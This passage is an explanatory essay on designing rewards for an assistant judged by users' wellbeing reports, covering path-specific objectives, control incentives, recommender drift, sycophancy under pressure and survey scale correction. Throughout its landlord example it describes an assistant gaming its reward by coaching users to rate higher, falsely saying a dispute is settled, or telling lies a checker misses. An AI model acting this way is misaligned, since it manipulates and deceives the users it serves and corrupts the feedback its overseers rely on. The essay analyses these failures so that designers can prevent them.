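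| Action | Added to the ordinary report | Added to the counterfactual report |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the dispute | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Falsely say it is settled | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Coach the user to answer higher | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correct a groundless fear | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Coaching no longer earns any reward, and the developer doesn't have to list the remarks that count as coaching. But the false settlement now scores highest, because this objective still rewards effects that run through beliefs. Treating beliefs as delicate too would remove that reward, but it would also remove the credit for correcting the fear.

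The counterfactual report also excludes the 0.3 points that a grateful user adds to thank the assistant, an effect that randomising settlements and coaching separately could not detect. It credits the settlement with only 0.7 points, because this gratitude changes the user's answer without changing their wellbeing.

That is true by definition, but the developer still has to find the 0.7. When the reporting process and wellbeing are the only routes to the report, the counterfactual report equals the natural indirect effect through wellbeing, so estimating it requires the same untestable assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments generally can't identify path effects over several steps, and they calculate theirs in simulation. Estimates for real users may be possible. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to 2022 work by Carroll and others that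 gives one set of assumptions for inferring what people would have clicked on if their preferences had not changed. The method infers people's hidden preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour over long periods.

### What would have happened by default?

To use the objective, a designer has to estimate the course that the delicate state would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways, which need progressively less knowledge:

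- **Policy baseline:** choose a policy that you trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. For the assistant, this might mean predicting how the user would answer after a month with a plain version that never mentions ratings.
- **State baseline:** skip the policy and use a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself. A developer might assume that people's use of the scale drifts as it does among people who have no assistant.
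- **Fixed state:** assume the delicate state stays as it is. The developer would score the whole month using the scale as the user understood it on the first day.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rough substitutes. With any of them, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. If a developer estimates a user's normal way of answering from this month's conversations, the coaching in those conversations affects the estimate and is rewarded again.

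Carey and colleagues faced this requirement with their recommender system. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks the user actually makes. But if the model learns from people who have seen many posts, its predictions include the effects of changed opinions. One solution they suggest is to train the model on data from people who each saw only one post. Similarly, a developer could use data from people who have never talked to the assistant to learn how people answer the life-satisfaction question, though such data would be little help in predicting how any particular user answers.

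Several earlier proposals turn out to be path-specific objectives with different choices of delicate state and default.

| Proposal | Delicate state | What replaces its actual course |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces ratings | Its state after another action drawn from the same policy |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | The function that a safe policy would have led to |
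| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | The function in force now |
| Frozen model of the user's preferences | The user's preferences | The preferences at the start |

Current-reward-function optimisation and frozen preferences both use a fixed state, so they need no simulation, but they become less accurate as people change for ordinary reasons. Decoupled approval needs no prediction because the second action is a real one, but its default is whatever the assistant currently does, which may include a lot of coaching.

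### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective on a simple problem. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long way round or a short path along a river, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push them into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
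| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
| Push the person | The person falls in; 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person off the path and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it evaluates every plan with that position fixed on the path. In that evaluation, pushing does not clear the short way, so the short way is worth 0 and the agent takes the long way for 1 point.

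A designer could get the same result here by penalising the push. With a penalty of 11 points, the ordinary agent's behaviour would be worth −1 and the path-specific agent's 1. Farquhar and colleagues used an easy case so they could check the result against a correct reward. They intend the method for states where nobody can write that reward down.

Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent take a random action one time in ten, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, because the person's fixed state was now "in the river". They think this flexibility is often what a designer wants, since the agent adapts to a change that it had no reason to cause.

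It is also a little chilling, because the agent walks past the person in the water to get its ice cream, and nothing in its reward concerns the person. An assistant that accidentally taught its user to answer generously would likewise take the new habit as its starting point and have no reason to undo it. If the user had misread the question and thought that 0 was the best score, the assistant would have no reason to correct them either. Carey makes a similar complaint about applying Taylor's rule to a shutdown button. The rule removes the system's incentive to influence the instruction and lets it prepare for either one, but gives it no incentive to keep the person who decides properly informed.

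### A recommender that changes its users

The second experiment used a simulation of content recommendation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built in 2020. Small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return. By assumption, users also became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones.

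This selection favours networks that make their users predictable, even if no single network plans to do so. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may earn loyalty by serving people well but shouldn't try to change their tastes. They then selected networks by the clicks each would have received if users' preferences had followed a default course. The policy baseline set this default by recommending articles at random.

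All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. With the effects through preferences left out of the reward, recommendations stayed about as accurate and users' loyalty changed at about the same rate as before. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

But the drift didn't stop. Some of it happened even when the articles were random, since users grew fonder of anything they saw. Accuracy made it worse, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy moved each network to a different set of users at every step. It seemed to reduce the drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later these networks became more accurate than the others, and their users' preferences drifted further.

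The simulation shows that a system can keep changing a delicate state after training stops rewarding it for doing so. It can't show how much real recommenders change people, because the drift is built in.

### Influence without an incentive

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this problem in 2021, in response to the recommender proposal by Carey and colleagues. They describe a mobile game in which an AI system chooses an opponent for each new player and earns whatever the player then spends. The game sells a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. A new player who loses to a strong opponent carrying the flashy sword will blame the defeat on their equipment and buy the same sword. Armstrong and Gorman cite a real patent for a similar tactic.

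To remove the incentive, the designer has the system predict what players would buy if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match. A player who thought the two swords were equally good before the match would buy the cheaper one, whichever opponent they faced. The system therefore no longer gains by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Losing to a mace makes players overrate maces, but it also teaches them something about how to use one. The system therefore has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but had not changed their ranking. It has never seen such a player, because the two changes always occur together. Two explanations fit its data equally well:

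- Players buy the mace because they overrate it. On this explanation, a player with the original ranking buys the longsword, and the manipulation earns nothing.
- Players buy the mace because they have learned how it works. On this explanation, a player with the original ranking still buys the mace, and the manipulation pays as well as ever.

More data may not help much, because the few players who learn about maces without changing their ranking are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist does.

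Coaching could cause the same confusion, since a remark about other people's scores can change both the user's beliefs and how they use the scale. A system that has only seen these changes together can attribute the higher answer to either. If it attributes the rise to the change in belief, the reward again includes the 1.5 points from coaching, even though the developer has correctly declared the reporting process delicate.

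Carey and colleagues had themselves briefly warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it. After Armstrong and Gorman's objection, they agreed that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing something else. They had called their concept a "control incentive", which Everitt and colleagues renamed an *instrumental* control incentive in *Agent Incentives* to make clear that it covers only influence used as a means to reward. Armstrong and Gorman thought "side effect" made the problem sound too mild, since a system in the mace example can learn to act exactly as if it were trying to manipulate the player.

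### Is the reporting process stable?

Farquhar and colleagues respond to the objection by adding a third condition. A delicate state must also be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive to open the box is then enough to keep it closed. They point out that stability was also an unacknowledged condition of the earlier proposals.

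No number of harmless outcomes can prove that a state is stable, since a single bad outcome from innocent behaviour would show that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they add that this stability could fail if the content that most interests someone, given their current views, is also the content that radicalises them.

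The reporting process seems unstable at first. When Gallup asked people about politics, it unintentionally lowered their life evaluation scores by 0.6. If a few routine questions can shift scores that much, a month of well-meant conversation surely can too.

But stability concerns harm, and accidental changes to the reporting process are less harmful than accidental changes to a person's politics. A user who drifts into answering 8 instead of 7 has lost nothing, unless wellbeing consists in the judgment itself. Coaching was harmful in the landlord example mostly because it took the place of real help. Once coaching earns no reward, it no longer competes with settling the dispute. The remaining problem is that each accidental shift makes it harder to estimate how the user would have answered by default, and the whole method depends on that estimate.

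Suppose a warm manner comforts users and also makes them rate more generously. The comfort raises the counterfactual report, so training makes the assistant warmer, and raw ratings rise by more than wellbeing does. The reward may still be right, but anyone who judges the assistant by its average rating will think too highly of it.

Carey's thesis calls this kind of influence an *impact incentive*. A system has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy leaves that variable further than some chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not this helps the system earn reward. The test on a diagram is easier to meet than the one for instrumental control, because it requires directed paths from the decision to the variable and from the decision to the reward, but not from the variable to the reward. When the reward is the counterfactual report, the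 wellbeing graph has no path from the actual reporting process to the reward, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on that process. An impact incentive remains possible because the graph still has an arrow from the action to the reporting process.

A designer can reduce impact directly by subtracting from the reward a penalty for the distance between the variable and its baseline. Carey points out that this gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the variable the designer wanted to protect, because the system gets more reward by holding that variable in place. An assistant with this penalty would stop coaching the user, but it would also have a reason to interfere if the user began to think differently about the scale after talking to a friend.

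The better method depends on what the designer is worried about. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the designer is worried about deliberate manipulation but welcomes ordinary change, such as people discovering new interests. Impact penalties suit cases where the designer wants to prevent a change whatever its cause. For example, a platform might want its recommender to resist political extremism that content creators are promoting.

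A path-specific objective requires knowing how the same user would have answered in a counterfactual world. A penalty has the practical advantage that it can compare the average behaviour of two groups, which an experiment can measure. For example, a developer could penalise a new assistant if its users and users of a plain assistant gave a fictional tenant's life different ratings on average.

Carey also warns that redrawing the diagram can make an incentive disappear, and credits Paul Christiano with the example of *Q-learning*. A Q-learning system learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. If the diagram shows the whole system pursuing reward, the system has an incentive to shape its future situation, but if the diagram shows only the part that picks the highest prediction, the future situation is a side effect. The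 system and any harm it does are the same in both cases, so a developer who finds no incentive to coach should check that the diagram describes what training reinforces.

### Counterfactual reports from language models

Researchers can rerun a language model from the same starting point, which makes counterfactual reports much easier to obtain from models than from people.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, used this to study models that change their answers under pressure from a user. They wanted a model's answer to respond to evidence but not to insistence, which is difficult because a user who disagrees may be supplying either. Their test therefore uses a hidden fact with two possible values and gives the model clues of stated reliability, so the correct probability is known exactly. The same disagreement counts as evidence when it comes from a reliable source and as pressure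 when the user only insists.

Under pressure, a model with about 7 billion parameters reversed its answer 77% of the time, and a smaller one did so 91% of the time. Changing the writing style or the user's prestige reversed no answers. To correct for the pressure, Yang and Yeung run the model twice, once on the real prompt and once on a version that removes the pressure but keeps the evidence. They then copy the internal activity that determines the answer from the second run into the first, so that the model in effect gives the answer it would have given without the pressure.

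| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity from a pressure-free run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A version that needs only one run | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Pushing the model's activity in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 |

A model trained only to resist pressure almost stopped responding to evidence, with an update score of 0.01. This is a warning against dealing with coaching by making the reward less sensitive to reports in general. The two-run method also worked on models from two other families, though none of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters.

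*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) includes path effects in the training reward. The method measures how strongly one part of a text influences a later part, subtracts the influence that travels through the text in between, and uses the remainder to help calculate a coherence score. The reward combines this score with accuracy. The paths it separates all lie within the model's text, where the researchers can calculate each influence directly, and none of them runs through a person.

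Yang and Yeung's perfect scores depend on someone being able to write the pressure-free prompt. This is easy when the pressure is a separate sentence that an editor can delete, but they expect the method to correct too much or too little when the same words carry both pressure and evidence. Some coaching would be hard to edit out for this reason. For example, "Most people in your position answer 8" pushes the user towards a number, but if it is true, it also gives them evidence about how other people's lives are going.

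## How should a designer model the way a user arrives at a report?

A remark like "Most people in your position answer 8" can affect both a user's wellbeing and how they use the scale. A designer can reward one effect and not the other only if the graph has separate variables for wellbeing and scale use. Farquhar and colleagues name four difficulties in using path-specific objectives outside a simulation. The designer has to find the right graph, estimate the effects along its arrows, observe mental states such as beliefs, and decide, partly on moral grounds, which parts of the world are delicate.

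### From the question to the number

Survey psychologists usually divide answering a question into four steps. According to *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*, people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, use them to form a judgment, and then select a response. Earlier questions can affect all four steps. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong adds a fifth step, editing the answer before giving it. An assistant's remarks could affect the same steps.

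| Step | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Understand the question | Discuss the flat at length just beforehand, so that the user takes "life as a whole" to mean everything else |
| Recall | Bring up the user's closest friends |
| Judge | Remind the user of a much worse flat they had years ago |
| Choose a number | Say that most people in the user's position answer 8 |
| Edit the answer | Say how much a good score would mean to the people who built it |

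*Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999) describes experimental precedents for the first three rows. In one study, satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question came first, presumably because people then had their marriage in mind. But when an introduction announced both questions together, the correlation was only 0.18. People seem to have taken the second question to mean life apart from their marriage, which they had just described.

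In another experiment, people who recalled three good recent events rated their lives at 8.9 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 7.1 for people who recalled three bad ones. When the events were at least five years old, the ratings were 7.5 after good events and 8.5 after bad ones. Schwarz and Strack think people counted recent events as part of their present life but used old events as a standard for judging it.

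A designer shouldn't copy effect sizes from this literature. Schwarz and Strack gave passing moods a large role, but *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* reports that later studies generally found little or no effect of mood. The experiments are more useful as a list of possible arrows for the causal graph. That list is incomplete because the four-step model neglects motivational and social sources of error (Tourangeau, 2018, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*). A graph for the assistant also needs variables for how much effort the user makes and whether they answer.

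Splitting the reporting process into steps helps because some steps are more closely related to wellbeing than others. If the assistant changes only how the user reads the question or picks a number, the user's wellbeing stays the same. Reminding them of their friends may cheer them up as well as raise their answer. On the life-satisfaction theory, a lasting change in the judgment is a change in wellbeing. A designer can therefore hold the reading of the question, the choice of number and the editing at their default values without much controversy, but has to justify any treatment of recall and judgment. A single "reporting process" variable would force the designer to treat all five steps the same way.

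Farquhar and colleagues warn that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. One workable rule is to split a variable whenever the designer wants to reward a change in one part of it but not in another.

### Which arrows to draw

The wellbeing graph began with three arrows from the assistant's action to living conditions, beliefs and the reporting process, but it needs at least three more.

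Living conditions and beliefs affect each other. A user whose heating works again will notice, and a user who learns their rights may write to the landlord. A causal influence diagram can't contain a loop, so the designer has to draw a copy of each variable for each week and let this week's beliefs affect next week's living conditions.

Living conditions can also affect how people report their wellbeing. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* describes interviews with 100 people in the United Kingdom about how they use the life satisfaction scale. Many did not use the top of the scale, and major shocks in people's lives seemed to change what its points meant to them.

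The arrow from living conditions to the reporting process matters when the designer decides which arrows to cut. To remove the incentive to influence a delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows into it from both the system's action and the rest of the world. Suppose that after a month in a warm flat the user expects more of life and scores the same life 0.2 points lower. The settlement, worth 1.0, then raises the ordinary report by only 0.8. If the designer cuts only the arrow from the action to the reporting process, the assistant still gets 0.8. If the designer also cuts the arrow from living conditions, the assistant gets the full 1.0.

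### Three ways to treat beliefs

If the designer holds the reporting process at its default, coaching adds nothing to the score. The designer still has to decide how much credit to give for effects that occur through the user's beliefs, and has at least three options.

| Action | All beliefs held at their default | Only the assistant's direct influence on beliefs cut | Only effects through false beliefs cut |
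|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the dispute | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Falsely say it is settled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coach the user to answer higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct a groundless fear | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the designer holds all beliefs at their default, the score is calculated as if the user never learns that the dispute is over, so it leaves out the 0.4 points of relief from the settlement.

In the next option, the designer cuts the arrow from the assistant's action to beliefs but keeps the arrow from living conditions to beliefs, so the user can still learn from the world, through the landlord's letter or the plumber's visit. Settling gets its full 1.0, as long as the user would have heard about it in time without the assistant. The lie gets nothing, because the user's living conditions contain no evidence that the dispute is settled. But the correction also gets nothing, because the lease's terms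 were the same all along.

Advice often improves a life by changing what someone does, but under this option the assistant also gets no credit for those improvements, because they start with a change in belief. If the assistant explains how to claim the deposit and the user claims it, the assistant gets no credit for the money. The assistant could also deceive the user by arranging things in the world, such as by booking a plumber to measure the boiler for a repair that nobody has agreed to pay for. The user would draw the wrong conclusion from the visit, and their relief would count.

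Cutting only the effects of false beliefs gives the scores that most people would want. But whether an effect counts under this rule depends on the content of the belief as well as the path, so a graph alone can't express the rule, and someone has to find out which beliefs are false.

This is feasible in the landlord dispute, since a checker can read the correspondence and the lease. Even an unreliable checker would help. If it catches four false settlements in five, and a caught lie scores nothing, a lie scores 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 points on average, well below the 1.0 for a real settlement. That is still more than the score for doing nothing, so an assistant that can't settle the dispute would lie. To prevent that, the penalty for a caught lie would have to be more than 0.3 points.

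These sums assume that the checker catches every kind of lie equally often, but training would favour the lies it misses. The assistant might comfort the user by saying that the landlord feels bad about the whole thing, which no document records. Much of what people discuss with an assistant is also undocumented, such as whether a friend was annoyed or whether a new job will work out. An assistant can also mislead with true statements, as it could when soothing Alice about her health.

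A reasonable compromise is to credit effects through beliefs only when a record can confirm the belief, and to treat all other beliefs as delicate. The assistant would then get credit for showing the user the lease clause but not for guessing kindly about the landlord's feelings, even if the guess is right. Withholding credit for correct guesses is a real loss for users who mostly want to talk. Even a hedonist might accept the compromise, since a developer can't tell in advance which comforting lies the user will never discover.

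### What a wrong graph costs

| Mistake | Result in the landlord example |
|---|---|
| The graph has no arrow from the action to the reporting process | Coaching scores 1.5 and the assistant does it |
| The graph includes the choice of a number but not what comes to mind | The assistant stops mentioning other people's scores and brings up the user's friends instead |
| The designer cuts only the assistant's direct influence on beliefs, but the graph has no arrow from living conditions to beliefs | Settling scores 0.6 instead of 1.0 |
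| The designer cuts the arrow from beliefs to wellbeing | The assistant has no reason to correct the fear, and the user goes on lying awake |

If the designer leaves out an arrow, the assistant can still influence the report through that channel, and if the designer wrongly cuts one, the assistant gets no credit for real help. In this example, the two mistakes harm users about equally. A user misses a 1.0-point improvement if the assistant coaches instead of settling, and a user whose only problem is the groundless fear misses a 0.9-point improvement.

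But a developer is much more likely to notice a wrongly cut arrow than a missing one. If an arrow is wrongly cut, users will complain that the assistant never tells them anything reassuring, or stop using it. A missing arrow produces rising scores, which look like success. The harm from a missing arrow also grows with training, because the system keeps finding better ways to use the open channel, while the loss from a wrongly cut arrow has a limit. So it is probably safer to cut a doubtful arrow and restore it if evidence shows it carries real help. But a designer who cut every doubtful arrow would be left rewarding little besides the repairs.

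### What should the default be?

A designer also has to choose the default action, which so far has mostly been doing nothing. A developer whose users already have an assistant may prefer to compare with a plain version of it. Suppose the plain version's friendly manner makes users 0.3 points more generous in their reports. If that version is the default, those 0.3 points stay in every action's score. This doesn't change which action scores highest, but a developer who reads the scores as gains over having no assistant will overestimate them by 0.3 points.

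The timing of the default matters too. Suppose the user would have reread the lease in the third week and found the clause without help. Their fear would have gone by the end of the month anyway, so the correction adds nothing to the monthly report, although it spared them two weeks of bad nights. To credit the correction for that, the developer would have to ask for reports more than once a month or estimate wellbeing between them.

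### Estimating how a person uses the scale

To hold the reporting process at its default, the developer needs to estimate how each user turns a judgment into a number. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for years because they want to compare people who use the same scale differently.

One method is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented person whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also asked about five invented people who lacked clean drinking water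 and had varying amounts of political influence.

In the raw answers, Mexican respondents reported having less say than Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. King and colleagues then recorded only where each respondent placed themselves relative to the five invented people, and the order of the two countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of a man who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and suffers in silence.

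The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the invented people. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the level described in a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. In the simplest version, with two vignettes and no random error, King and colleagues calculate a person's actual level as:

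actual level = (own rating − low vignette) / (high vignette − low vignette)

Suppose a user rates a struggling tenant's life 3, a comfortable tenant's life 8 and their own life 6. Their level is (6 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.6. Coaching that adds 1.5 to all three ratings leaves the level at 0.6, but coaching that adds 1.5 only to the user's own rating raises it to 0.9. Subtracting the rating of a single fictional tenant has the same weakness.

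The vignettes also give the assistant something new to influence. If it persuades the user that other tenants have terrible lives, the user may rate the two vignettes 2 and 7 while still rating their own life a 6. Their corrected score then rises to 0.8, although neither their flat nor their rating of their own life has changed. An assistant rewarded for the corrected score would have an instrumental control incentive on the vignette ratings.

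King and colleagues also offer a statistical model that needs vignette answers from only a random part of the sample. It uses recorded characteristics, such as age and income, to predict how everyone else would use the scale. This saves money in a national survey. It would work less well for an assistant that says different things to different users, because two people with the same age and income might have heard very different things from it over the past month.

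### Rating the darkness of a circle

A person may fill in the details of a vignette from their own life, so two people rating the same text could be imagining different situations. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) added questions about pictures to avoid this, such as "How dark is this circle?" and "How curvy is this line?" They call any question whose true answer is the same for everyone a *calibration question*. Their survey had 18 of these, half with pictures and half with vignettes, and 33 questions about wellbeing, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The main analysis covered 3,358 Mechanical Turk workers who passed quality checks.

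A person's answers were close to a linear function of the average person's answers, so two numbers describe how that person uses the scale. The *shifter* measures how high their answers are in general, and the *stretcher* measures how widely they spread them:

person's answer = shifter + stretcher × average person's answer

Suppose that before meeting the assistant a user answers 10 points higher than average on every calibration question, and 20 points higher a month later, with a stretcher of 1 both times. Over the same month their life satisfaction score goes from 65 to 80. Subtracting the shifts gives corrected scores of 55 and 60, so only 5 of the 15 points are an improvement. If a friendly manner makes users happier and also makes them rate more generously on every scale, the same correction removes only the effect of the generous rating.

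Benjamin and colleagues found that people who rated the pictures higher also tended to rate their wellbeing higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. For the vignettes it was 0.39, perhaps because people imagined their own lives as they read them. The variance in wellbeing between people fell by more than half once the researchers corrected for scale use and random error. As a check, they also corrected people's ratings of their own height on the 0 to 100 scale, and the corrected ratings tracked height in ordinary units more closely. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, one evaluator, Kaiser, calls the method a major innovation but wants to see it tried on more diverse and reliable samples.

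The pictures suit a developer because an assistant has little reason to discuss the darkness of circles with anyone. But they reveal only habits that affect every scale, which Benjamin and colleagues estimate account for about three fifths of the differences in how people use scales. If an assistant remarked on what other people answer to the life-satisfaction question, the user's ratings of the circles probably wouldn't change. Vignettes about tenants are more likely to detect the effect of such a remark, but the assistant is also more likely to have influenced how the user rates them.

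Benjamin and colleagues say that researchers can ignore differences in scale use in a randomised experiment only if the treatment doesn't affect scale use. A developer can't assume this about an assistant. Even when the assumption holds, people with large stretchers count for more in the average effect, because their ratings rise more for the same improvement in their lives. An assistant rewarded for raw reports would therefore gain by concentrating on those users.

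A developer could ask the calibration questions before a user's first conversation and treat the scale use they measure as the default. When 2,472 people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation between people in the stretcher had persisted, but only 55% of the variation in the shifter, even though none of them had been talking to an assistant that was trying to raise their scores. A default set on the first day would therefore quickly go out of date for the shifter, which coaching is most likely to change.

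A correction for a single user is also noisy and biased when it is based on only a few calibration questions, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and other statistics for groups. A developer could use their method to compare two versions of an assistant, but it would be a poor way to compute a reward for each conversation.

Some people don't fit the two-number model because they use only a few focal points of a scale, a pattern studied in Barrington-Leigh (2024). If a user only ever answers 0, 5 or 10, coaching may leave their answer unchanged for weeks and then move it from 5 to 10 in one step. Barrington-Leigh estimates what such people would have answered on the full scale, and finds that education predicts who answers this way.

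### When clinicians doubt a report

All these methods assume that the user has a reasonably accurate view of their own life and differs from others only in how they express it. Psychiatrists often can't assume this. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) describes how psychiatrists check a patient's account against their own observations, what people close to the patient say, the usual pattern of the illness, and what the patient stands to gain. Someone facing detention in hospital may play down their symptoms, and someone seeking a controlled drug may exaggerate their distress. Someone who has spent years in institutions may have learned to describe their needs in a way that has little to do with standard assessments.

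Clinicians call it *collusion* when they accept an unreliable account without checking it, even if the patient was being honest. Tahseen argues that an AI system can do something similar when nobody has assessed how reliable its users' input is, training rewards agreement with that input, and nothing corroborates it. An assistant trained on raw satisfaction reports nearly meets all three conditions, although training rewards it for satisfying users, not strictly for agreeing with them.

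This suggests more variables for the graph. A user who thinks low scores bring extra help has a reason to answer low, so the graph should include what the user expects to happen as a result of the answer. Depression can make people dwell on the worst parts of their lives, which affects the recall step. If the assistant helps a depressed user notice what is going well, their report may rise because they see their life more accurately. Cognitive therapy aims for this change, but a designer who had held recall at its default would give the assistant no credit for it.

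Tahseen proposes that clinicians help write the rules for labelling preference data. These rules would specify when a reply that questions a distorted account is better than one that affirms it. Developers would publish how often clinicians agree on the labels and how a model behaves before and after training on them. The article is conceptual, and Tahseen leaves open whether involving clinicians would make systems safer.

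Clinicians can also discount a user's report too much. A user with a history of mania who reports a very good month may have had one, perhaps because the landlord fixed the heating. Tahseen writes that a clinician's task is to test an account, not to disbelieve it, and here the clinician could start by checking whether the heating was fixed.
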